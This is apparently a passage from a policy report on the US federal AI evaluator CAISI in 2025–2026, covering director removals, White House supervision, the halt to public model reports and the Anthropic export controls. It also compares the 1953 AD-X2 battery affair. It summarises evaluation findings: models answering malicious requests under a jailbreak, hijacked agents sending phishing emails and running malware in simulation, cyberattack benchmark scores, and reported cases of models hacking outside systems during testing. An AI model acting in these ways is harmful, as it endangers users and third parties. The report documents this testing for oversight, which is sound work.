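After the cuts, the office kept testing and published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. That doesn't settle the question either, because criticizing a Chinese company suited the administration's priorities and carried little risk for the staff. A better test would be whether they were willing to publish an equally critical report on an American model that the administration wanted to promote.

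## Directors removed and staff reporting to the White House, 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the evaluator, which was still called CAISI. Days later, Chris Fall was the director instead. Fall resigned in July, and by early December Commerce had not announced a permanent successor. In the autumn, the White House began taking over supervision of some of the evaluator's senior officials.

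### Collin Burns's four days

Burns started work on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* adds that, in the Post's account, the White House acted when it realized where Burns had worked. If so, Commerce had probably not cleared its choice with the President's staff.

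Commerce gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, reported that the department selected Fall while Burns was still in the "onboarding process". A Commerce official, whom the article does not name, thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but did not explain why.

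These versions agree reasonably well on the dates, since a new employee can spend the first week on onboarding. They differ on who made the decision and why. Commerce's choice of Burns and its switch to Fall are well established. The claims that the White House played a part in the switch and that Anthropic was the reason for it come from the Post's unnamed sources. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* later stated both as fact, but that isn't independent confirmation.

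The reported motive is plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government still needed to deal with Anthropic. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities. CAISI was assessing the risks of such models, so Burns would have supervised tests of his former employer's products during the dispute.

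That would have been a conflict of interest under any administration. Federal ethics rules normally bar new officials from matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. A director who could not take part in testing Anthropic's models would have been of limited use. But Commerce could have considered this before Burns started work. The reported objection was only to Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI before joining the office, kept his job. The quarrel with Anthropic therefore explains the removal better than a general worry about hiring from the industry does.

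No statute sets qualifications for the director, so Commerce could pick an AI researcher and then, in the same week, a science administrator, without showing that either met a standard. The director also doesn't need Senate confirmation. If Burns had needed it, the White House would have had to look into his career before nominating him, and senators could have asked him in public how he would handle tests of Anthropic's models. But confirmation is slow. NIST had no confirmed director from the start of 2025 until Arvind Raman took office on June 30, 2026, and the evaluator could have had a similar gap.

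Burns had no fixed term and no removal protection, so nobody had to give a cause for removing him. The decision formally belonged to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who appoints NIST's staff. But the President can dismiss a Secretary at will, so White House officials who speak for the President can usually get the decision they want on a post like this. Congress could have protected the post by law, within constitutional limits.

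### Chris Fall's three months

During Trump's first term, Fall directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, a major funder of research in the physical sciences. A Commerce spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for the United States to lead the world in evaluating frontier models.

In May, Commerce announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic and signed a letter that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. It describes the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually affect other developers. Also in June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal and summarized in Gizmodo's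 *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, was restricting a company whose models Fall's staff tested. A finding that those models were safer than Lutnick believed could have weakened the Secretary's case. Fall would have had no more legal protection than Burns if CAISI had made such a finding, but there is no evidence that it did or that Lutnick asked for a particular result.

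On July 20, Commerce confirmed that Fall was resigning. It gave no reason, and Trump's spokesperson declined to comment, Quartz (2026) reported. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

This explanation could be true, but Commerce had not mentioned it in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and described him as the scientific leader the center needed. Raman had been at NIST for less than three weeks when Fall resigned, so he must have started looking for a replacement before or just after he arrived. That timing is consistent with either a planned departure or a decision in June that Fall should go.

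The lack of a fixed term mattered whether Fall was meant to be temporary or to stay. A temporary director has little reason to start a long dispute with the department over a test, and little time to win one. If Fall was meant to stay, neither he nor Commerce had to tell Congress or the public why he left. A statute could have required the Secretary to tell Congress when a director left and why. This would have been much weaker than removal protection, but it would at least have produced an official reason.

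### An acting director who also runs NIST

Raman became acting director when Fall left and kept his post as head of NIST. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it had not announced one twenty weeks later.

No law sets a deadline for naming a permanent head of the evaluator. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long most acting officials can serve, usually to 210 days, but it applies only to posts that require Senate confirmation. The head's post does not, so an acting head can serve for as long as the Secretary likes.

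The arrangement removes a step from the chain of command, because Raman as director now reports to himself as head of NIST. Previously, a director who disagreed with NIST's leadership about a report could argue with the head of NIST, who could then take the matter to the Secretary or refuse to. Neither official was legally independent, but anyone ordering a change to a finding would have had to persuade two people with reputations to protect, rather than Raman alone.

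Raman reports directly to the Secretary, so he can defend the evaluator at a higher level than Burns or Fall could. But he also has to protect the budget and staff of NIST, which has more than 2,000 other employees. If he refuses to soften a report on an AI model, he could lose support for NIST's work on quantum computing or manufacturing, whereas a full-time director would have fewer other projects at risk.

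Running NIST also leaves him limited time for the evaluator. The senior staff below him probably make more of the decisions about which models to test and how to interpret the results, which makes the White House's interest in those staff more important.

### Three officials and two new supervisors

On October 12, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the evaluator, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The report did not name the three officials and cited an unnamed White House official as its source for the move.

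According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the office six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. If that date is right, Fall had two supervisors in the White House, in addition to the leaders of NIST and Commerce, for most or all of his time as director.

In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who wanted CAISI to publish again, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt to its reports (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to Secretary of Commerce Lutnick, the Secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency. His choice of addressees suggests that people in Congress already thought the two White House officials were more able than Lutnick to restart the reports.

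The two unnamed officials gave The Information different accounts of how this came about. The Commerce official said Lutnick asked the White House to get involved. The White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. Each account favors the speaker's own side, but reporting by Axios in June independently supports the claim that coordination was poor. Axios found that Fall and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others competed for influence over AI policy.

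The White House also needed technical staff. David Sacks, one of the main architects of Trump's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Cairncross's office was losing its head of policy, Thomas Lind, and had already lost a deputy policy official, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). Several people told Nextgov/FCW that morale there had dropped sharply, partly because people in government and industry doubted how the office was handling AI and cybersecurity. Moving three experts from CAISSI would have helped fill these gaps, but it would also have put them under an office in difficulty.

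Losing three senior people is serious for an office as small as CAISI, which was not hiring in the autumn. If the three went on loan and stayed on NIST's payroll, they would also take up part of CAISI's $10 million budget. At NIST's average cost of about $238,000 per employee, that would be around $714,000 a year, or 7 percent of the budget, and senior staff probably cost more than the average.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in the story ABC News carried on November 8. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently "been asked" to report informally to "an office of the White House". They did not say which office, or how many officials the request covered. This may be the plan The Information had described, before it was formally carried out, or a wider request to other staff. The White House did not answer the Associated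 Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

An informal request has no legal effect. The evaluator's staff still work for NIST, and Kratsios and Cairncross have no evident legal power to order them to rewrite a report. Raman and Lutnick do, and both serve the President, whom Kratsios and Cairncross advise. A suggestion from Kratsios or Cairncross could therefore have much of the effect of an order.

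An informal reporting line is also hard to trace. When an agency formally lends an employee to the White House, it normally records who went, for how long and who pays. Asking some officials to brief a different boss does not redirect money, so Commerce probably did not owe Congress the notice that section 505 requires for a reorganization. No statute specifies whom the evaluator reports to, and officials can change its supervision by phone.

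### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced another group of senior officials, the "Super Intelligence Force", on social media, days after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

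Trump described the group's job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in the technology, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* describes it as a task force that advises on AI strategy. Neither description puts it in charge of CAISSI or of testing models. Clayton can ask the evaluator for information and try to settle disputes between the agencies that want its help, but his coordinating role does not by itself give him authority over NIST's employees.

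The Force could still affect what the evaluator does. Clayton has the President's backing to set priorities across the government, and his requests could compete with those of Kratsios, Cairncross, Raman and Lutnick. Bessent could also cause conflict. Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. If the two still disagree about a model's risks, CAISSI's officials could end up answering to one man while the other sits on the group that is supposed to coordinate them.

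### The argument over closeness to the President

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could politicize decisions on serious matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They fear officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages work on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped the government would rely on "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy for the public's benefit.

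Having staff report to the White House makes a practical difference, even if Lutnick could already have ordered a change to a report on the President's behalf. If staff discuss unfinished results directly with the President's advisers, political officials can object before NIST has reached a conclusion. It is easier to drop a planned test or soften the wording at that stage than to suppress a finished report, and outsiders are much less likely to find out.

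The administration's dispute with Anthropic, which has lasted much of 2026, creates another risk besides deference to industry. The White House reportedly removed Burns because he had worked at Anthropic, and administration officials might welcome a harsh finding about the company's models and a mild one about a competitor's. Even an accurate report criticizing an Anthropic model could now look like part of the dispute, which would make it less useful to other governments and to companies deciding whether to use the model.

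Others argue that working closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. Its lack of prominence was a problem. Axios reported that when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its contact in the government was Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact for such concerns. Its measurements have little effect if the people making decisions about a model don't see them, and three officials who work beside those people could make sure they do.

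The argument about money is weaker. Months before the reported transfer, the administration had asked Congress to more than double the evaluator's budget, and Kratsios and Cairncross cannot appropriate money. They could defend a larger request inside the White House or persuade other agencies to pay for tests. There is no public sign that anyone has promised CAISI more money in return for the change in supervision.

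Neither side has yet identified a finding that the White House altered, or one that received more attention because of the move. Such evidence is hard to get because public reports have stopped, so outsiders have few new results to compare with officials' statements. The evaluator could brief the White House and still control its own conclusions if it had a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish. It now has an acting director with another full-time job, and its senior staff have been told informally to report to someone else.

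## The halt to published model evaluations, June 2026

Until June 2026, outsiders could judge CAISI's work by reading its reports on individual AI models. Administration officials then told the center to stop publishing them, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. At least two more came out that summer, but there appear to have been none since August.

### What CAISI used to publish

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

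The security results were more lopsided. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI had classed as inaccurate or misleading.

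Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The result suited him, but CAISI gave enough detail for other researchers to check much of it. That November, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

The last report before the halt, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on May 1, 2026 (CAISI, 2026), shows most clearly what an independent test can add. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, after adding private tests, which DeepSeek was therefore unlikely to have trained it on. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming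 language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam statistics. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single score. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

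### The instruction to stop

The government had already become less open about CAISI's work in May. That month, the Commerce Department removed part of its website without explaining why, Transformer reported. The deleted section named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as additional companies that had agreed to testing and described what the tests would involve. The agreements probably continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

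On June 9, the *Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's summary says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The *Journal* expected CAISI to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

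The White House did not deny the report. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials believed the order directed a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump had signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The Treasury leads the process with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards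 and Technology" (NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, so the center has a role only if NIST's director or one of the lead agencies gives it one.

The order offers voluntary testing before release for "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order names several officials for the NSA director to consult on that decision, but not the Secretary of Commerce or the director of NIST.

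The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process concerns cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI's reports had also covered science, mathematics, software engineering and political bias. A general halt to model reports went further than the order required, so officials must have chosen it.

The order lets the government share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it has no provision for informing the public. Senator Ted Budd, in his June letter about the halt, took the order to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording is ambiguous because the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after mentioning both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of results, and the phrase could refer to the threshold alone.

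In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not make clear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. It also noted that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Keeping the results on those companies' models private may therefore not break any promise.

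The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Outsiders can't tell from these pages what role, if any, CAISI has in the framework.

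### Reports published after the halt

The halt either ended quickly or had exceptions. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released. The model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing a cyberattack.

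CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also contains results that favor the Chinese model. For example, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. This is modest evidence that CAISI's staff could still publish results that didn't fit the message of American dominance.

The report's appendix also gives scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos whose abilities had reportedly helped prompt the halt. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1 percent and GLM-5.2 21.4 percent. CAISI ran these tests with some of the American companies' safeguards turned off to measure the most the models could do.

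Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

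| Report released | Models examined | Main result | Results on political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 94 percent compliance with malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8 percent for American models | Yes |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | No |
| *Reported halt, June 2026* | | | |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model released in December 2025 | No |
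| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the best American models at hacking | No |

The Kimi K3 report, last updated on August 12, appears to be the center's latest published evaluation of a particular model. In November, the Associated Press wrote in a story carried by ABC News that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That description fits the autumn better than the summer, but it is too broad even for the autumn, because on November 24 the center released draft guidance on testing methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft explains how to run one kind of test and does not report what any current model can do.

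The timing does not fit the reported reason for the halt. CAISI published two reports in July, while officials were still working on the framework, and seems to have stopped publishing after they finished it in August. The White House may have imposed new limits, or CAISI may have been short-staffed, since it had no permanent director and was about to lose senior staff to the White House. Nobody in the government has given a public explanation.

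### Questions from Congress

Budd, a Republican, supported much of the administration's policy. In his letter of June 26, he agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign adversaries could steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

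On August 13, Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking for the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports, removing information about the company agreements and ousting two directors (Khanna, 2026). He requested an answer by September 1.

Khanna also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for these and publish the results "as appropriate". He was right that the results were missing, but the June halt can't explain it, because the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had already left them out. CAISI may have dropped the tests to save money or for some other reason.

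Five Democratic senators had written on August 3 about a related matter, asking the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They argued that the existing approach was creating uncertainty for industry and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) had six addressees, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nobody from CAISI or NIST.

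Commerce is not publicly known to have replied to Khanna's questions. A Secretary has no legal obligation to answer a letter from a member of the minority party. When the Associated Press asked about the evaluator in November, the White House gave only a general statement that mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisory council.

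### The Mythos and Fable decision

On June 12, three days after the *Journal*'s story, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees who were not US citizens, after officials cited a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no way to keep the models available only to Americans, so it disabled them for everyone.

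In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said this was the first known time the government had effectively told a leading AI company to shut off its models because they weren't safe for the public.

Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. That clause covers only that section, so the Commerce Department could still use its separate powers over exports. On June 18, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Commerce to confirm which export rule it had used and to explain its "evaluation methodology".

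Anthropic disputed the technical basis for the controls, saying the jailbreak was narrow, revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and produced behavior also available from other public models, including GPT-5.5. An evaluator could have tested these claims by trying the same technique on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and comparing the answers. CAISI had suitable methods. For its GLM-5.2 report, it tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. But its published safeguard tests did not include Fable 5. The American models it tested were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus. CAISI has not published any test of Anthropic's claims.

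According to Transformer, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the outcome.

Other officials made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter that led to the takedown, though accounts of his influence differ. A senior official praised his handling of the matter to Axios, but Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to Trump in which Lutnick seemed to matter less than some others. They included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.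 Transformer also cites a *Politico* list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos, none of whom was from CAISI.

The technical documents that the companies published with their models support the same conclusion. Anthropic's document on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found, but none that CAISI found. This evidence is limited because the companies write these documents themselves and CAISI may have given them findings in confidence.

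Nobody outside government knows what CAISI's tests of the model found, and this is the main gap in the evidence. If the tests showed that the safeguards were easy to bypass, they may have supported the decision, even though CAISI did not make it. If they showed that Anthropic was right, officials imposed the controls against the advice of their own experts.

By the time the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, it had intervened in another release. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The delay was meant to allow time for safety evaluations, the kind of work CAISI exists to do, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model.

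### Altering, withholding or ignoring a finding

No public evidence shows that anyone altered a CAISI finding, for example by changing a score or softening a conclusion. A crude change would be risky because the July reports contain detailed numbers and methods, and other laboratories could repeat many of the tests.

The evidence that officials withheld findings is stronger. The *Journal*'s sources described a general instruction to stop publishing, the White House did not deny it, and members of both parties wrote to the administration about it. But nobody has identified a finished report that officials blocked, and the July reports show that the instruction was either temporary or incomplete.

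The evidence that officials ignored CAISI's findings comes mainly from the Mythos and Fable decision. It shows that the center was not leading the government's response, but not that officials disregarded a particular result. Elected officials can also properly act against a technical finding after weighing it against diplomacy or the economy, though if the finding is public, they have to explain why.

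Withholding results makes the other two harder to detect. If CAISI had published its tests of Fable 5 in June, Congress could have compared them with Lutnick's decision. Selective publication can also mislead people even if no one changes a number. If the evaluator publishes full reports on Chinese models and uses American ones only for comparison, readers will learn much more about the weaknesses of DeepSeek and Kimi than about those of the models most Americans use.

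### The case for secrecy

A detailed evaluation can show attackers which model is best at finding software flaws, which safeguards are weak and what kind of request gets past them. Publishing the test questions also makes the test less useful, because developers can train their models on the answers. Releasing results that draw on classified knowledge about weapons or on unfixed vulnerabilities could do serious harm. These are good reasons to keep some material secret, and they are stronger for hacking and biological weapons than for mathematics or political bias.

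CAISI's reports show that it can publish results without the dangerous details. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes a private test of sensitive biology questions and shows how often each model answered, but does not print the questions. The Kimi K3 assessment reports how far the model got in a simulated attack, but does not give instructions for repeating it. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" suggests a similar compromise, in which officials would have to justify removing specific details rather than withhold whole reports.

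But even a summary can help an attacker. CAISI reported publicly that both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help develop cyberattacks, and Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.2 back from people who have already downloaded it. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can usually fix a weakness before CAISI publishes anything. In that respect, the security argument against publishing is weaker for many reports on American models than for the reports CAISI did publish. But the best American models are much better at hacking, so a weakness in their safeguards could be more dangerous until the company fixes it.

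Secrecy also harms security. Companies and local governments need to know which models are safe to use, and most of their staff can't read classified reports. Jake Taylor, whose biography credits him with establishing the center, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks should be public and that people should be able to interpret the results. He wrote after several companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during testing. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that greater openness could prevent. Delaying publication for a few weeks while a company fixes a flaw would address many of the security concerns, but an indefinite halt would also protect officials from explaining an unwelcome result.

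## Two earlier clashes between the Commerce Department and its scientists

Commerce officials told the department's scientists to withhold test results long before 2026. In March 1953, they told the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, to withhold its finding that a powder for car batteries did not work. Within three weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the Bureau's director. In September 2019, Commerce officials had another of the department's agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), rebuke its own forecasters after they contradicted President Trump about a hurricane.

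### The battery powder

The powder, AD-X2, was a mixture of two common salts, sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, sold it as a way to revive dead batteries. As a car battery discharges, the material on its plates turns into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the change. If the battery sits discharged for a long time, the lead sulfate forms larger crystals that make it hard to charge. Slow, repeated charging can still revive it without any additive. Ritchie told customers to charge the battery this way after adding the powder, so many of them saw a dead battery recover and credited AD-X2.

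The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history. Its chemists put the powder in some cells of a battery and left others untreated, to separate the powder's effect from that of charging. They found no benefit, either in the Bureau's own tests or in those it ran for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, and the Post Office, which pursues mail fraud. In January 1951 the Bureau published the results in a circular that identified the products only by code. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of that year.

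The Bureau had also made mistakes. Its policy was to neither endorse nor condemn a named product, but in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against misleading advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin and send out 50,000 copies. In 1949 the head of the Bureau's battery work had tested the powder on his own initiative and then avoided admitting it, which helped Ritchie claim that the government had condemned his product without a trial.

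Allen Astin, who became director in 1952, tried to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result because, he said, he had never agreed to a change in the rule for diluting the battery acid. Astin had nothing in writing to show that he had.

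### From the laboratory to the Secretary

Ritchie got more support from politicians. After he asked his distributors to write to Congress, 28 senators and one congressman contacted the Bureau about AD-X2 in the second half of 1951. Staff of the Senate's small business committee then got the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run tests. In December 1952 the committee issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist who had been advising Ritchie, said these tests proved the powder's value "beyond reasonable doubt".

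MIT had reached no such conclusion. The press release left out an MIT researcher's comment that he could not connect the effects he saw with any benefit in normal use. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid much weaker than a working battery normally contains.

President Dwight Eisenhower's administration took office the next month, promising to help business. Weeks put Craig Sheaffer, a former president of a pen company, in charge of the Bureau and asked him to investigate. When the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail stamped "Fraudulent" in late February, Weeks asked the Postmaster General to lift the order, and the Postmaster General suspended it within days. On March 4 Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving out any information on battery additives.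 A Commerce official told the Bureau to burn its copies of the 1951 circular, but the two sides agreed to lock them away instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data so that it would survive.

Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation on March 24. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". Time's *The Alchemy of Batteries* called the testimony at the committee's June hearings "speculative, unreal and alchemical".

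Weeks's one serious argument was that, although the Bureau was not a regulator, its test results could lead other agencies to restrict a company's advertising or cut off its mail, and a small business could hardly fight back. That was a good reason to have somebody check the tests, and Astin had already proposed this to Weeks in writing. He had suggested one outside committee for the Bureau's operations and another for its scientific work, and had received no answer.

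### A statute and a Senate vote

Congress had founded the Bureau by statute in 1901, and the Senate had confirmed Astin in May 1952, but neither prevented his removal. The director served at the pleasure of the President, without the civil service protections that other staff had. No administration had ever asked a Bureau director to resign, but this was only a custom. Weeks could ask for Astin's resignation without showing that the tests were wrong. Eisenhower accepted the resignation on April 1.

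The White House reportedly pushed Collin Burns out of the AI evaluator in April 2026. It could have done so even if a statute had established his office and the Senate had confirmed him, because only legal protection against removal limits dismissal itself.

### Astin's return

The columnist Drew Pearson revealed the dismissal on the morning Weeks testified, and major newspapers attacked it within days. History Today's *AD-X2* describes how Bureau employees arriving for work on April 3 found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. The American Physical Society warned that the affair would make it harder for the government to recruit scientists. As many as 400 Bureau employees threatened to quit. Some of them worked on guided missiles and fuzes for the military, and the official in charge of that work wrote that losing them would be "a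 major catastrophe".

The protests put Weeks under pressure, but the most effective resistance came from people whose help he needed. He had promised the Senate he would get "the best brains" to examine the Bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the government, to review the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, also sat on the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists that the Bureau's statute required. Bronk refused to take on the review unless Astin stayed, at least temporarily.

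On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him on but stressed that this was not permanent. Weeks later asked the Visiting Committee to suggest candidates for the post. Its members unanimously urged him to keep Astin, and in August he did. He also moved the Bureau out of Sheaffer's control, and Sheaffer resigned in September.

On October 30, the Academy's panel called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found AD-X2 to be "without merit". Astin had already got his job back two months earlier, because Weeks could not get a credible review without the Academy, and the Academy was free to refuse. The statute helped indirectly by giving outside scientists a formal role at the Bureau and access to the Secretary.

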